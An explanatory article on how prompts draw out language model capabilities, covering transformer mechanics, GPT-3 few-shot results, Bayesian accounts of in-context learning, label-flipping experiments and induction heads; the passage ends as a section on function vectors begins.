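# How prompting elicits language model capabilities: the roles of context, training distribution and architecture

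## What a prompt is and how a language model answers it

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a document continues. A prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model, which may include instructions, worked examples, or a question. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses "prompting" to mean wording this input so that the model performs a desired task, without changing the model itself. The same model may solve a problem under one wording and fail under another, which makes it hard to determine what the model can do, since every test must use a particular wording.

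### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "What is 2 + 2?", a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports an average of about 0.7 words per token for GPT-3. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Judging by the token numbers in OpenAI's guide to the input format of its gpt-oss models, "2 + 2" becomes four tokens: "2", a plus sign with the space before it, another space, and "2".

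The tokens then go through the network. Most language models use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original version had one half for the source sentence and one for the output; GPT models keep only the second half. The context is everything the model can read at that moment, and one run of the network over it is called a forward pass. The pass first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from the model's weights, and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The 2017 model had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, while GPT-3 had 96 layers and vectors of 12,288.

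Each layer does two things. The attention step moves information between positions. For every position it computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one position with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. Dividing by √dₖ stops the products from growing so large that training slows down. Several of these computations, called heads, run side by side with different weights. A mask blocks all later positions, so the result at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward step comes after attention and uses a small two-layer network to process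 each position separately. The first 2 and the plus sign can therefore affect what the network computes at the end of the question only through attention.

At the last position, a final transformation and another softmax turn the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around the model may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same prompt can produce different answers. The software then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end or, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, until the context window is full.

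### Three causes in one formula

Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability that the model gives this answer is

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

or, in words, the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end. The equation holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so it says nothing about language models in particular. What belongs to a particular model is the factor on the right, and one forward pass computes it.

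Three things determine that factor: the context x, the weights and the architecture. The user or a program can change the context. Training sets the weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt contains. The architecture (the number of layers, the mask, the longest context the network accepts) limits which functions of x any setting of the weights can express. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, so a sentence 3,000 tokens back could not affect its next token, and further training would not have changed that.

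This separation suggests how to find the cause of a failure. If another prompt makes the same model succeed, the weights were adequate and the first prompt caused the failure. If no prompt helps but further training of the same network does, the weights were inadequate. If training fails as well, the architecture may be the cause. In practice the causes are never this easy to tell apart, because nobody can try every prompt.

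The formula gives the probability of an exact string, which is different from the probability of a correct answer. If every token of a reply had probability 0.99, a reply of eight tokens would have probability 0.92, and one of 36 tokens would have probability 0.70. But "4", "four" and "2 + 2 = 4" all answer the question, so the probability of a correct answer is the sum of the probabilities of every string that a grader would accept.

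### What a chat product adds to the message

When a person types "What is 2 + 2?" into a chat window, the question is only a small part of x. OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss describes the rest. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a label gives the role of the message's source. The shortest possible input is the user's question inside these markers, followed by a marker that opens a new message and the label "assistant". The text ends there, and the most likely continuation is what an assistant would write next.

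Real inputs are longer and begin with a system message that contains the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the current date and a level of reasoning effort. A developer message follows, with instructions such as "Use a friendly tone" and definitions of the tools the model may call. If the model outputs a call to a weather function, the surrounding software runs the function, adds the result as another message and runs the model again on the whole sequence. When the user asks a follow-up question such as "What about 9 / 2?", the software includes the earlier question and answer in the new input because the model's weights hold no record of them.

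Formats differ between developers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records that model families write the same role with entirely different special tokens, which each model's training fixed. The tokens serve a purpose that ordinary words would serve badly. Some early formats marked turns with the plain words "human" and "assistant", and the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) points out that a model may confuse such labels with the same words elsewhere in a text. A marker that never occurs in the pretraining text avoids this. Some software also adds content that nobody typed. The tokenizer of the Dream-7B models, according to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), inserts a default system message calling the model a helpful assistant. (Dream does not generate strictly from left to right, but its chat format works in the same way.)

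### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning models

A base model has gone through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the tokens of a huge collection of documents. It continues text and has not been trained to treat a question as a request. Post-training then trains the model on instructions with good responses, on people's preferences between responses, or on solutions that earned a reward. This changes the weights, so the same x leads to different probabilities, and an answer becomes likely to follow a question. The model also learns the format used in post-training. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that base models take plain text while their instruction-tuned versions work better with role markers, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly outside its own format.

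Reasoning models, such as the gpt-oss models, are post-trained models that write out reasoning before they answer, without being asked to. The guide's sample reply to "What is 2 + 2?" appears to be 36 tokens long, of which 18 are reasoning (a restatement of the question and the remark that this is simple arithmetic), 10 are markers and labels, and 8 are the sentence the user sees. In the formula, all 36 belong to y, so the answer depends on the reasoning as well as on the prompt. When the next question arrives, the software should drop the old reasoning and keep only the answer. After a tool call, however, it should keep the reasoning, because the model needs it to continue.

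### One question, three prompts

The effect of context is easiest to see in a base model, which has had no later training in how to respond to a question. One example is "What is 48 plus 76?", a sample item from the arithmetic tests of Brown and colleagues, presented in three ways.

On its own, the question could come from many kinds of document. Another question might follow it on a quiz page, a blank line in an exercise book, or a complaint about homework on a forum. The answer 124 is one of many plausible continuations, and its probability may be low even if the network would get the sum right in a text where an answer came next. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, describe such failures in GPT-3. When they asked for a translation from French without giving examples, the model often produced another French sentence, or a row of underscores as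 if for a student to fill in.

Now suppose the question comes last on a worksheet headed "Answer key" and is followed by the word "Answer:". The items above it are a subtraction, a word problem and a multiplication, each with its solution. A number fits here better than a new question or a blank, and the correct number fits best because the solutions in an answer key are mostly right. The kind of document makes the correct answer likely, so the earlier items need not be additions.

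Demonstrations work by repetition. A prompt might have no heading, just three sums in the form "Q: What is 12 plus 30? A: 42", followed by a new question with an empty "A:". Text that has repeated a form three times usually repeats it again. The examples also specify details that an instruction might leave open, such as giving the result in digits and stopping after it. But examples can mislead the model. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3, when given a single example, sometimes treated the example and the new item as parts of one continuing story.

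### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

Before 2020, researchers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. To see how far one could get without fine-tuning, Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on dozens of datasets without changing its weights. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only an instruction. In the one-shot condition it also contained one demonstration, and in the few-shot condition it contained as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On multiple-choice tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers instead of having it write one.

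| Task (accuracy in %) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit addition, 13-billion-weight model | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

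The figures are for the full GPT-3, except in the second row. Memorisation cannot explain much of the arithmetic, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions. The method was general because one set of weights handled all these tasks, and a new task needed a page of text instead of a training run. Few-shot scores were still well below those of fine-tuned models on many datasets.

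Demonstrations can show a model what form its answer should take. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the final word of a passage, but nothing in an ordinary passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank sentences. GPT-3 scored lower with one such example than with none, but with more examples it scored ten points higher than with none.

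Reynolds and McDonell went further, arguing that demonstrations often helped GPT-3 locate a task it had already learned rather than teaching it a new one. Their best argument is that ten sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the weights. They also tested the idea on French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On what they took to be the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3, the original style of prompt scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A prompt with only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten.

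The evidence is thin because it covers only one task and one language pair. The published result with 64 examples was higher, at 38.3, and on a smaller model the colon prompt did slightly worse than the ten-example one. The account also fits some rows of the table less well than others. GPT-3 could hardly remove inserted symbols from words without examples, and Brown and colleagues thought it likely that the model learned such artificial tasks from the prompt. They left open to what extent the model recognises a given task or learns it, and researchers have since studied how demonstrations have their effect.

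All of this concerns base models from 2020. In a post-trained model, the chat format and the later training serve much of the purpose that demonstrations served for GPT-3. OpenAI's guide, for example, gives gpt-oss a sum without any demonstrations.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

The two-digit addition scores in the table show the difference between performance and capability, which people often confuse when they talk about models. GPT-3 had the same weights in all three conditions, so the 23-point difference between 76.9% and 100% comes from the prompt. Each score measures performance, which is how often the model answered correctly when the questions came in one particular form. A capability is what the model is able to do, given a suitable context. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same distinction between possessing a capability, which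 it calls competence, and manifesting it successfully. Elicitation is the effort to raise performance to the level of capability through better prompts, tools or light further training.

Let a template τ turn each test question q into a prompt τ(q). The model's performance under τ is the average, over all questions, of the probability of a correct answer given τ(q). Elicitation by prompting is then a search for a τ with a high average, and the best score so far is a lower bound on what the model can do. The template must not contain the answers, since almost any model would look able if the prompt included the solution.

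A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability, though it gets stronger the harder people have tried to raise the score. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with demonstrations, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings and none did well, which is stronger evidence than the first failure alone. A single success also proves little, since about half of GPT-3's answers on this test were right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading too much into either a failure or a success. It also suggests checking the model's probabilities, because a base model that cannot reply in the format a test requires may still assign more probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

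*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, argues that a claim about capability is a claim about a test configuration unless it states how the testers elicited the answers. By its account, most of the literature omits this. For example, a paper that reported only the zero-shot score of the smaller model in the table, 15.4%, would have concluded that the model cannot add two-digit numbers. The same model scored 73.0% with one demonstration and 55.5% with fifty.

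## How examples in a prompt tell the model which task to do

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 recognised a task from its demonstrations or learned it from them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out the first possibility mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In one of their examples, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Without the first two lines, "a physicist" would be just as natural, so the demonstrations must make a nationality likely.

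The sentences of a pretraining document usually have something in common, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Concepts are not stated in the text, so a model has to infer them from earlier sentences to predict the next word well. If it applies the same inference to a prompt, it will find the concept that the demonstrations share.

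### Demonstrations as evidence

In symbols, the account is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, which also covers concepts that vary continuously.) The first factor is the prediction that would be right if the concept were known. The second is the probability of the concept after reading the prompt, called its posterior. By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the concept's prior probability, which reflects how common it was in pretraining, times the probability of the prompt under that concept. The inference is "implicit" because nobody programmed this calculation into the network. The claim concerns only the probabilities that come out, and leaves aside which components produce them.

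Suppose a prompt could come from one of two concepts: a list of names and nationalities, with a prior of 0.01, or ordinary text, with a prior of 0.99. The odds in favor of the list start at 1 to 99. If each demonstration is five times as likely under the list as under ordinary text, each one multiplies those odds by five. In this example, the right answer has probability 0.9 in the list and 0.1 in ordinary text.

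| Demonstrations | Odds, list to ordinary text | Posterior of the list | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 5 : 99 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 125 : 99 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 3,125 : 99 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

One demonstration barely changes the posterior here, while five bring it close to 1, although the weights are the same in every row. Other parts of a prompt can supply the same evidence. Reynolds and McDonell's colon prompt translated as well with no examples as with ten, which would correspond to a posterior already close to 1 before the first example.

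### What the theorem requires

A prompt made of examples doesn't read like natural text. In a real biography, the word "German" is almost never followed by a new line and "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is very improbable under every concept the model has learned. Standard results on Bayesian inference assume that the data come from the same distribution as the model, or that the observations are independent, and neither is true here. Xie and colleagues therefore had to prove that the inference still works.

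In their setting, a process generates each training document by drawing a concept and then producing tokens from a hidden Markov model. This Markov model moves at random through unseen states, with probabilities fixed by the concept, and emits a token at each one. A prompt consists of n independent demonstrations of k tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a new line. The last token of each demonstration is its output, and all demonstrations come from one concept, θ*.

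The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that θ* is one of the concepts in it. It also assumes that the delimiter is not much more likely under one concept than under another. The start of a demonstration must resemble what follows a delimiter in training text. No move or token can be impossible under θ*, since a single impossible token would permanently rule out the right concept.

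The main condition is that θ* differs enough from every other concept θ:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KLⱼ measures how much the two concepts' predictions for token j of a demonstration differ on average, and the sum covers all k tokens. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each demonstration and from the delimiter. In the example above, each demonstration favoured the list by a factor of five. The list would still gain with every demonstration if the unnatural joins could favour ordinary text by a factor of up to three, but the condition would fail if that factor could reach six.

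When the condition holds, the posterior odds of every wrong concept shrink exponentially with n. The theorem states that the model's top prediction then becomes the best possible one as n goes to infinity, but it does not give the number of demonstrations a real prompt needs. Longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet, because every token, including those in the input, adds to the sum on the left. So the input text is evidence about the task even apart from its label. For concepts too similar to tell apart, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the extra error falls roughly as 1/k.

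### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of meaningless letter strings. It has five concepts and 1,000 training documents, totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on it. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and has no attention. The prompts contained 0 to 64 demonstrations, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. The results below are for 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens.

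| Model (accuracy in %) | Vocabulary of 50 tokens | Vocabulary of 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2 | 98.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 95.8 | 99.2 |

In-context learning required a mixture of concepts in the training data. When the data had only one concept, extra demonstrations did not help. In-context learning also failed when the model was trained on random transitions, which contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training data.

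Models trained on GINC also reproduced some odd behaviour of GPT-3. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, the first few demonstrations lowered accuracy below its level with none, and accuracy recovered as more were added. Brown and colleagues had seen a similar drop in GPT-3 on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar structure initially interferes with the model's predictions.

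Because GINC follows the theory's assumptions, these results show that data meeting those assumptions are sufficient for in-context learning. They are weaker evidence about GPT-3, because its training text was not generated from five known concepts as GINC was.

### Recognising a task or learning a mapping

Suppose the demonstrations are film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". A model could recognise the task as sentiment classification, which it knows from pretraining, and label the next review from that knowledge. It could also learn from the pairs which reviews get which label. Both methods give the same answer with ordinary demonstrations, so researchers changed the labels to tell them apart. If a task has two equally common labels and the test items keep their original ones, accuracy should be as follows.

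| Labels in the demonstrations | Recognition only | Learning the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Stays high | Falls to about 50% |
| Flipped ("negative" for good reviews) | Stays high | Falls towards 0% |
| Unrelated words ("foo" and "bar") | About 50% | Stays high |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and normally gave 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered nearly every model's score by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The researchers concluded that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels. Like Reynolds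 and McDonell, they thought the models had already gained the ability to do the tasks in pretraining.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from another source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the real set of labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, but by at most 2 when the model scored the text given each label (the channel method). Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. These results are compatible with the theorem, since the inputs and the format are also evidence about the concept.

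The claim about labels soon met objections. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) pointed out that the effect of wrong labels varies widely between datasets, which averages hide. On one hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. The paper fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels and called the slope "sensitivity". Average sensitivity over 17 classification datasets was as high as 0.309, which means accuracy fell by about 31 points when all labels went from right to wrong. Sensitivity on individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

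A second measure from the same paper gives the share of the benefit of demonstrations that depends on correct labels:

GLER = (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − no demonstrations)

If a model scored 90% with correct labels, 80% with random ones and 50% with no demonstrations, random labels would remove 10 of the 40 points gained from demonstrations, a ratio of 0.25. A small drop in accuracy can therefore be a large share of the gain from the demonstrations.

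In many cases, sensitivity was low because the model could barely do the task even with correct labels, so wrong labels could do little harm. Some of the high values also need correcting, because where one label is rare, wrong labels change how often each label appears in the prompt, and this alone can shift the answers. With balanced demonstrations on such datasets, sensitivity fell but was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 0.31 for GPT-J. Min and colleagues report a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for GPT-J on a dataset of financial text.

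Accuracy also misses some of the effect, because it depends only on which label the model ranks highest. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability of the correct label instead. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit. Wherever correctly labelled demonstrations beat guessing, random labels almost always lowered the average log probability of the correct answer. For LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, the drop was 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. If these are natural logarithms, the correct label typically kept about 60% and 45% of its former probability. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations and was stronger in larger models. Min and colleagues had used 16 demonstrations and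 only one model above 20 billion weights, so they would have seen little of it.

The Bayesian account is consistent with both findings. In an invented example, a model considers two explanations for a set of labelled reviews: the usual labelling, in which the correct label has probability 0.9, and a coin toss, in which each label has probability 0.5. The usual labelling starts out 10,000 times as likely as the coin toss. Each correct label multiplies those odds by 1.8 and each wrong one by 0.2, so one of each multiplies them by 0.36. After 16 random labels, half of them correct, the usual labelling is still about 3 times as likely. After 32, again half correct, the coin toss is more than 1,000 times as likely. Random labels could therefore do little harm in a short prompt and a great deal in a long one.

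Both explanations also account for why random labels can work better than no demonstrations, since both imply that a label comes next, which ordinary text does not. Kossen and colleagues found that random labels raised the probability of correct answers in some small Falcon models. They attributed the rise to the model recognising the task, using a distinction from Pan and colleagues (2023). Even in those models, correct labels worked considerably better.

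### Flipped and unrelated labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent rule that the model can learn, but the rule contradicts what the words mean. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels of demonstrations in six tasks and tested five model families, with 16 demonstrations per class. Small models' answers changed little. Measured against the original labels, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance, while that of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with instruction training, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the demonstrations overrode the meaning of the words in most cases but not all.

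Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but did well above chance with 540 billion. The largest models could even classify points described only by numbers, where word meanings don't help. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to learn from the prompt how inputs map to labels emerges with scale. The PaLM results support this best, because those models differ only in size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of several of its models, so their order in the study is partly an assumption.

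Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version of PaLM, did better than plain PaLM with unrelated labels, and the smallest model gained 9.6 points. But it was worse at following demonstrations with flipped labels. No Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell clearly below chance, while plain PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-trained and followed flipped labels well, Flan-PaLM's resistance to them may come from its particular training data.

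Using "foo" and "bar" as labels may not require the model to learn much, because it already knows the difference between a good and a bad review and only needs to find out which word stands for which. Kossen and colleagues ruled out this explanation by asking models to identify which of two researchers on the team had written each of their private messages to each other. No training corpus contained the messages, so a model could not know the two styles in advance. The LLaMA-2 models still did significantly better than chance, and the larger ones did best. This is the clearest evidence in the debate that demonstrations can teach a model a mapping it did not have.

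The same study found that when the labels contradicted the preference from pretraining, performance improved for a while and then levelled off, and extra instructions did not fully solve the problem. An ideal learner could overcome even a strong preference with few demonstrations. If the flipped labelling gives each flipped label a probability of 0.9 and the usual one gives it 0.1, every demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the flipped labelling by nine. Seven demonstrations would then outweigh a prior of a million to one against it.

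The levelling off may not continue in much longer prompts. Many-shot prompting, which uses hundreds of demonstrations or more, became practical as context windows grew. On the Bayesian account, it should mainly help with improbable mappings, because a familiar task needs only a few examples. In line with this, Min and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, but Wei and colleagues found that large models kept gaining from additional examples when the labels were unrelated.

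### What the Bayesian account leaves unexplained

*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to flipped and unrelated labels is still consistent with Bayesian learning. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities, which can be updated by counting examples. Suppose pretraining counts as 20 good reviews labeled "positive" and none labeled "negative". After 10 demonstrations that label good reviews "negative", the probability of "negative" for the next good review is 10/30, and after 40 it is 40/60. The probability shifts gradually, as it often does in real models.

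A stronger or weaker prior can fit almost any speed of adaptation, so a good fit is weak evidence for this argument unless the prior is estimated separately from the experiment. The effect of model size is also hard to explain this way. Larger models presumably associate praise more strongly with the word "positive", which by itself should make them slower to adopt flipped labels, but Wei and colleagues found that they adopted them more readily. Larger models could also assign more prior probability to unusual labellings, which might explain this result, but nobody has measured those priors independently.

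New tasks pose a more basic problem, because the theorem assumes that the concept behind the prompt was in the training data. In GINC, the model failed on unseen concepts, yet LLaMA-2 could tell two unknown writers apart. One possible explanation is that "these labels stand for two writers with different styles" is a general concept from pretraining, which the demonstrations then fill in. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might combine familiar meanings with familiar operations such as copying or reordering. Both explanations may well be right, but they blur the difference between recognising a task and learning one, and the theorem does not cover them.

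The theory does not explain one of the results from GINC. With the 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predicted held-out text equally well, with a loss of 1.33 each, but in-context accuracy was 81.2% for the smaller model and 84.7% for the larger. The margins of error overlap, but Xie and colleagues saw accuracy rise steadily with size and left the reason open. The theory assumes a perfect fit to the pretraining distribution, so it cannot explain differences between imperfect models. Kossen and colleagues also found that when the rule for the labels changed partway through a prompt, the models relied more on the demonstrations closest to the question. The theory does not explain this either, since their ideal learner would give equal weight to all the demonstrations.

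### Labels whose meaning comes from the context

Unrelated labels seem strange in an account based on familiar documents, because few documents use "foo" to mean that someone liked a film. Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, propose that the model has learned something more general. In ordinary writing many words get their meaning from the text around them. "She" may refer to a doctor in one story and a thief in the next, and the rest of the story has to be consistent with that. A model that predicts such text well must work out what the word stands for. When "foo" appears after several good reviews, the same skill can link it to the idea "I like the movie". (The name comes from a guessing game in which players reconstruct a story by asking yes-or-no questions.)

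This changes what the hidden variable is. In the theory of Xie and colleagues it was a set of transition probabilities in a hidden Markov model, which is a very simplified picture of language. Here it is the association z* between the labels and their meanings. Chiang and Yogatama assume a perfect model, texts that never contradict themselves, and demonstrations that are independent of one another once the association is known. If the inputs also resemble text that would occur under this association, then over T demonstrations

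average log p(correct label) ≥ (1/T) log p(z*)

The bound is weaker for unusual labels. If an association has a prior probability of 0.01, whose natural logarithm is −4.6, the average log probability of the correct label over 10 demonstrations is at least −0.46, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.63. For an association with a prior of one in a million, the bound guarantees only 0.25 over 10 demonstrations and 0.87 over 100. Using "positive" for bad films is such a rare association, so the framework predicts that flipped labels need many more examples.

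Chiang and Yogatama first tested the idea on an artificial language called Calcutec. Its texts are chains of logical deductions, and some symbols take on a new meaning in every document. A six-layer transformer trained on 50,000 of these documents learned to classify from demonstrations, including with combinations of meanings not seen in training. With only four demonstrations, however, its accuracy was 51% to 57%, where chance was 50%.

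They then tested a real model, GPT-2 Large, with 16 demonstrations. If models learn to handle arbitrary labels from words whose meanings change, such as pronouns, then pronouns should work well as labels even in a small model. The prompts therefore put each text in quotation marks, followed by "he thought" for one class and "she thought" for the other.

| Labels (accuracy in %) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews (CR) | Film reviews (MR) | Subjective or objective (Subj) |
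|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural words | 63.0 | 61.7 | 59.2 | 51.0 |
| "Foo" and "bar" | 51.7 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| "He" and "she" | 65.3 | 62.9 | 56.7 | 62.2 |

Pronoun labels beat "foo" and "bar" on all four tasks and beat natural words on three. This is a problem for the view that only large models can use labels unrelated to the task. But the sentence around the label also changed, and Chiang and Yogatama accept that they have shown only a correlation. They suggest that "foo" and "bar" did badly because these words are rare in training text. In Calcutec, by contrast, rare labels did about as well as common ones, though even the rare ones appeared in thousands of documents.

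The experiments on labels used GPT-2, released in 2019, and other models released no later than 2023. Most were base models with short context windows. The comparison between PaLM and Flan-PaLM gives some reason to expect that a post-trained model from 2025 or 2026 would handle arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" well and follow flipped labels less readily. The behaviour of text-davinci-002 and the far larger number of demonstrations that now fit in a prompt are reasons to doubt this.

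## What happens inside the network when it reads examples

The Bayesian account does not identify which parts of the network use the examples. Most research on the mechanism has focused on attention heads, because only attention can carry information from the examples to the question.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose the context is "red dax, blue kip, red", with each word and comma as one token. "Dax" and "kip" are invented words, so the model cannot have learned from training that "dax" follows "red". The table shows how the pair predicts "dax" as the next token.

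| Position | Token | What the earlier head adds | Matches the final "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing | no |
| 2 | dax | "comes after red" | yes |
| 3 | , | "comes after dax" | no |
| 4 | blue | "comes after a comma" | no |
| 5 | kip | "comes after blue" | no |
| 6 | , | "comes after kip" | no |
| 7 | red | "comes after a comma" | no |

At each position, the first head, in an early layer, attends mostly to the previous token and adds information about it to the current position's vector. At the final "red", the query of the second head, an induction head in a later layer, matches keys that encode "comes after red", so this head attends mostly to position 2. It then copies the identity of the token there, "dax", to the last position, which raises the probability of "dax" as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens. The induction head needs the information that the first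 head adds in an earlier layer, so an ordinary single-layer transformer cannot form one.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at many points in their training. They measured in-context learning as the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, this difference was below 0.15. In models of very different sizes, it rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token typically has about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, except in one-layer models, which never gained much in-context learning either.

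The models' errors changed as expected from the mechanism. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had occurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, such as a general ability of later layers to build on the output of earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which made the first head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. The researchers also ablated, or removed, heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward steps, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all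 in-context learning. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, and described the evidence there as correlational.

Later work has filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights that had to predict synthetic token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance, while the largest did much worse but stayed above it. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads arise in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. The training time before an induction head emerged grew roughly with the square of the context length.

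Few-shot prompts seldom repeat the question word for word, so a model that could only match exact text would rarely find an answer to copy. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that copied random sequences but also matched text that was merely similar. One test used lines such as "June lion: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. After a new pair of words, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. A head like this could classify by finding a similar example and copying its label. These cases were hand-picked, so we cannot infer from them how often models work this way.

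### Function vectors and task vectors

Copying also fails when the answer isn't in the prompt. If the examples are "hot → cold" and "up → down" and the question is "big", "small" has to come from the weights. The examples only need to show that the task is to give the opposite. In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector inside the network can carry this information.

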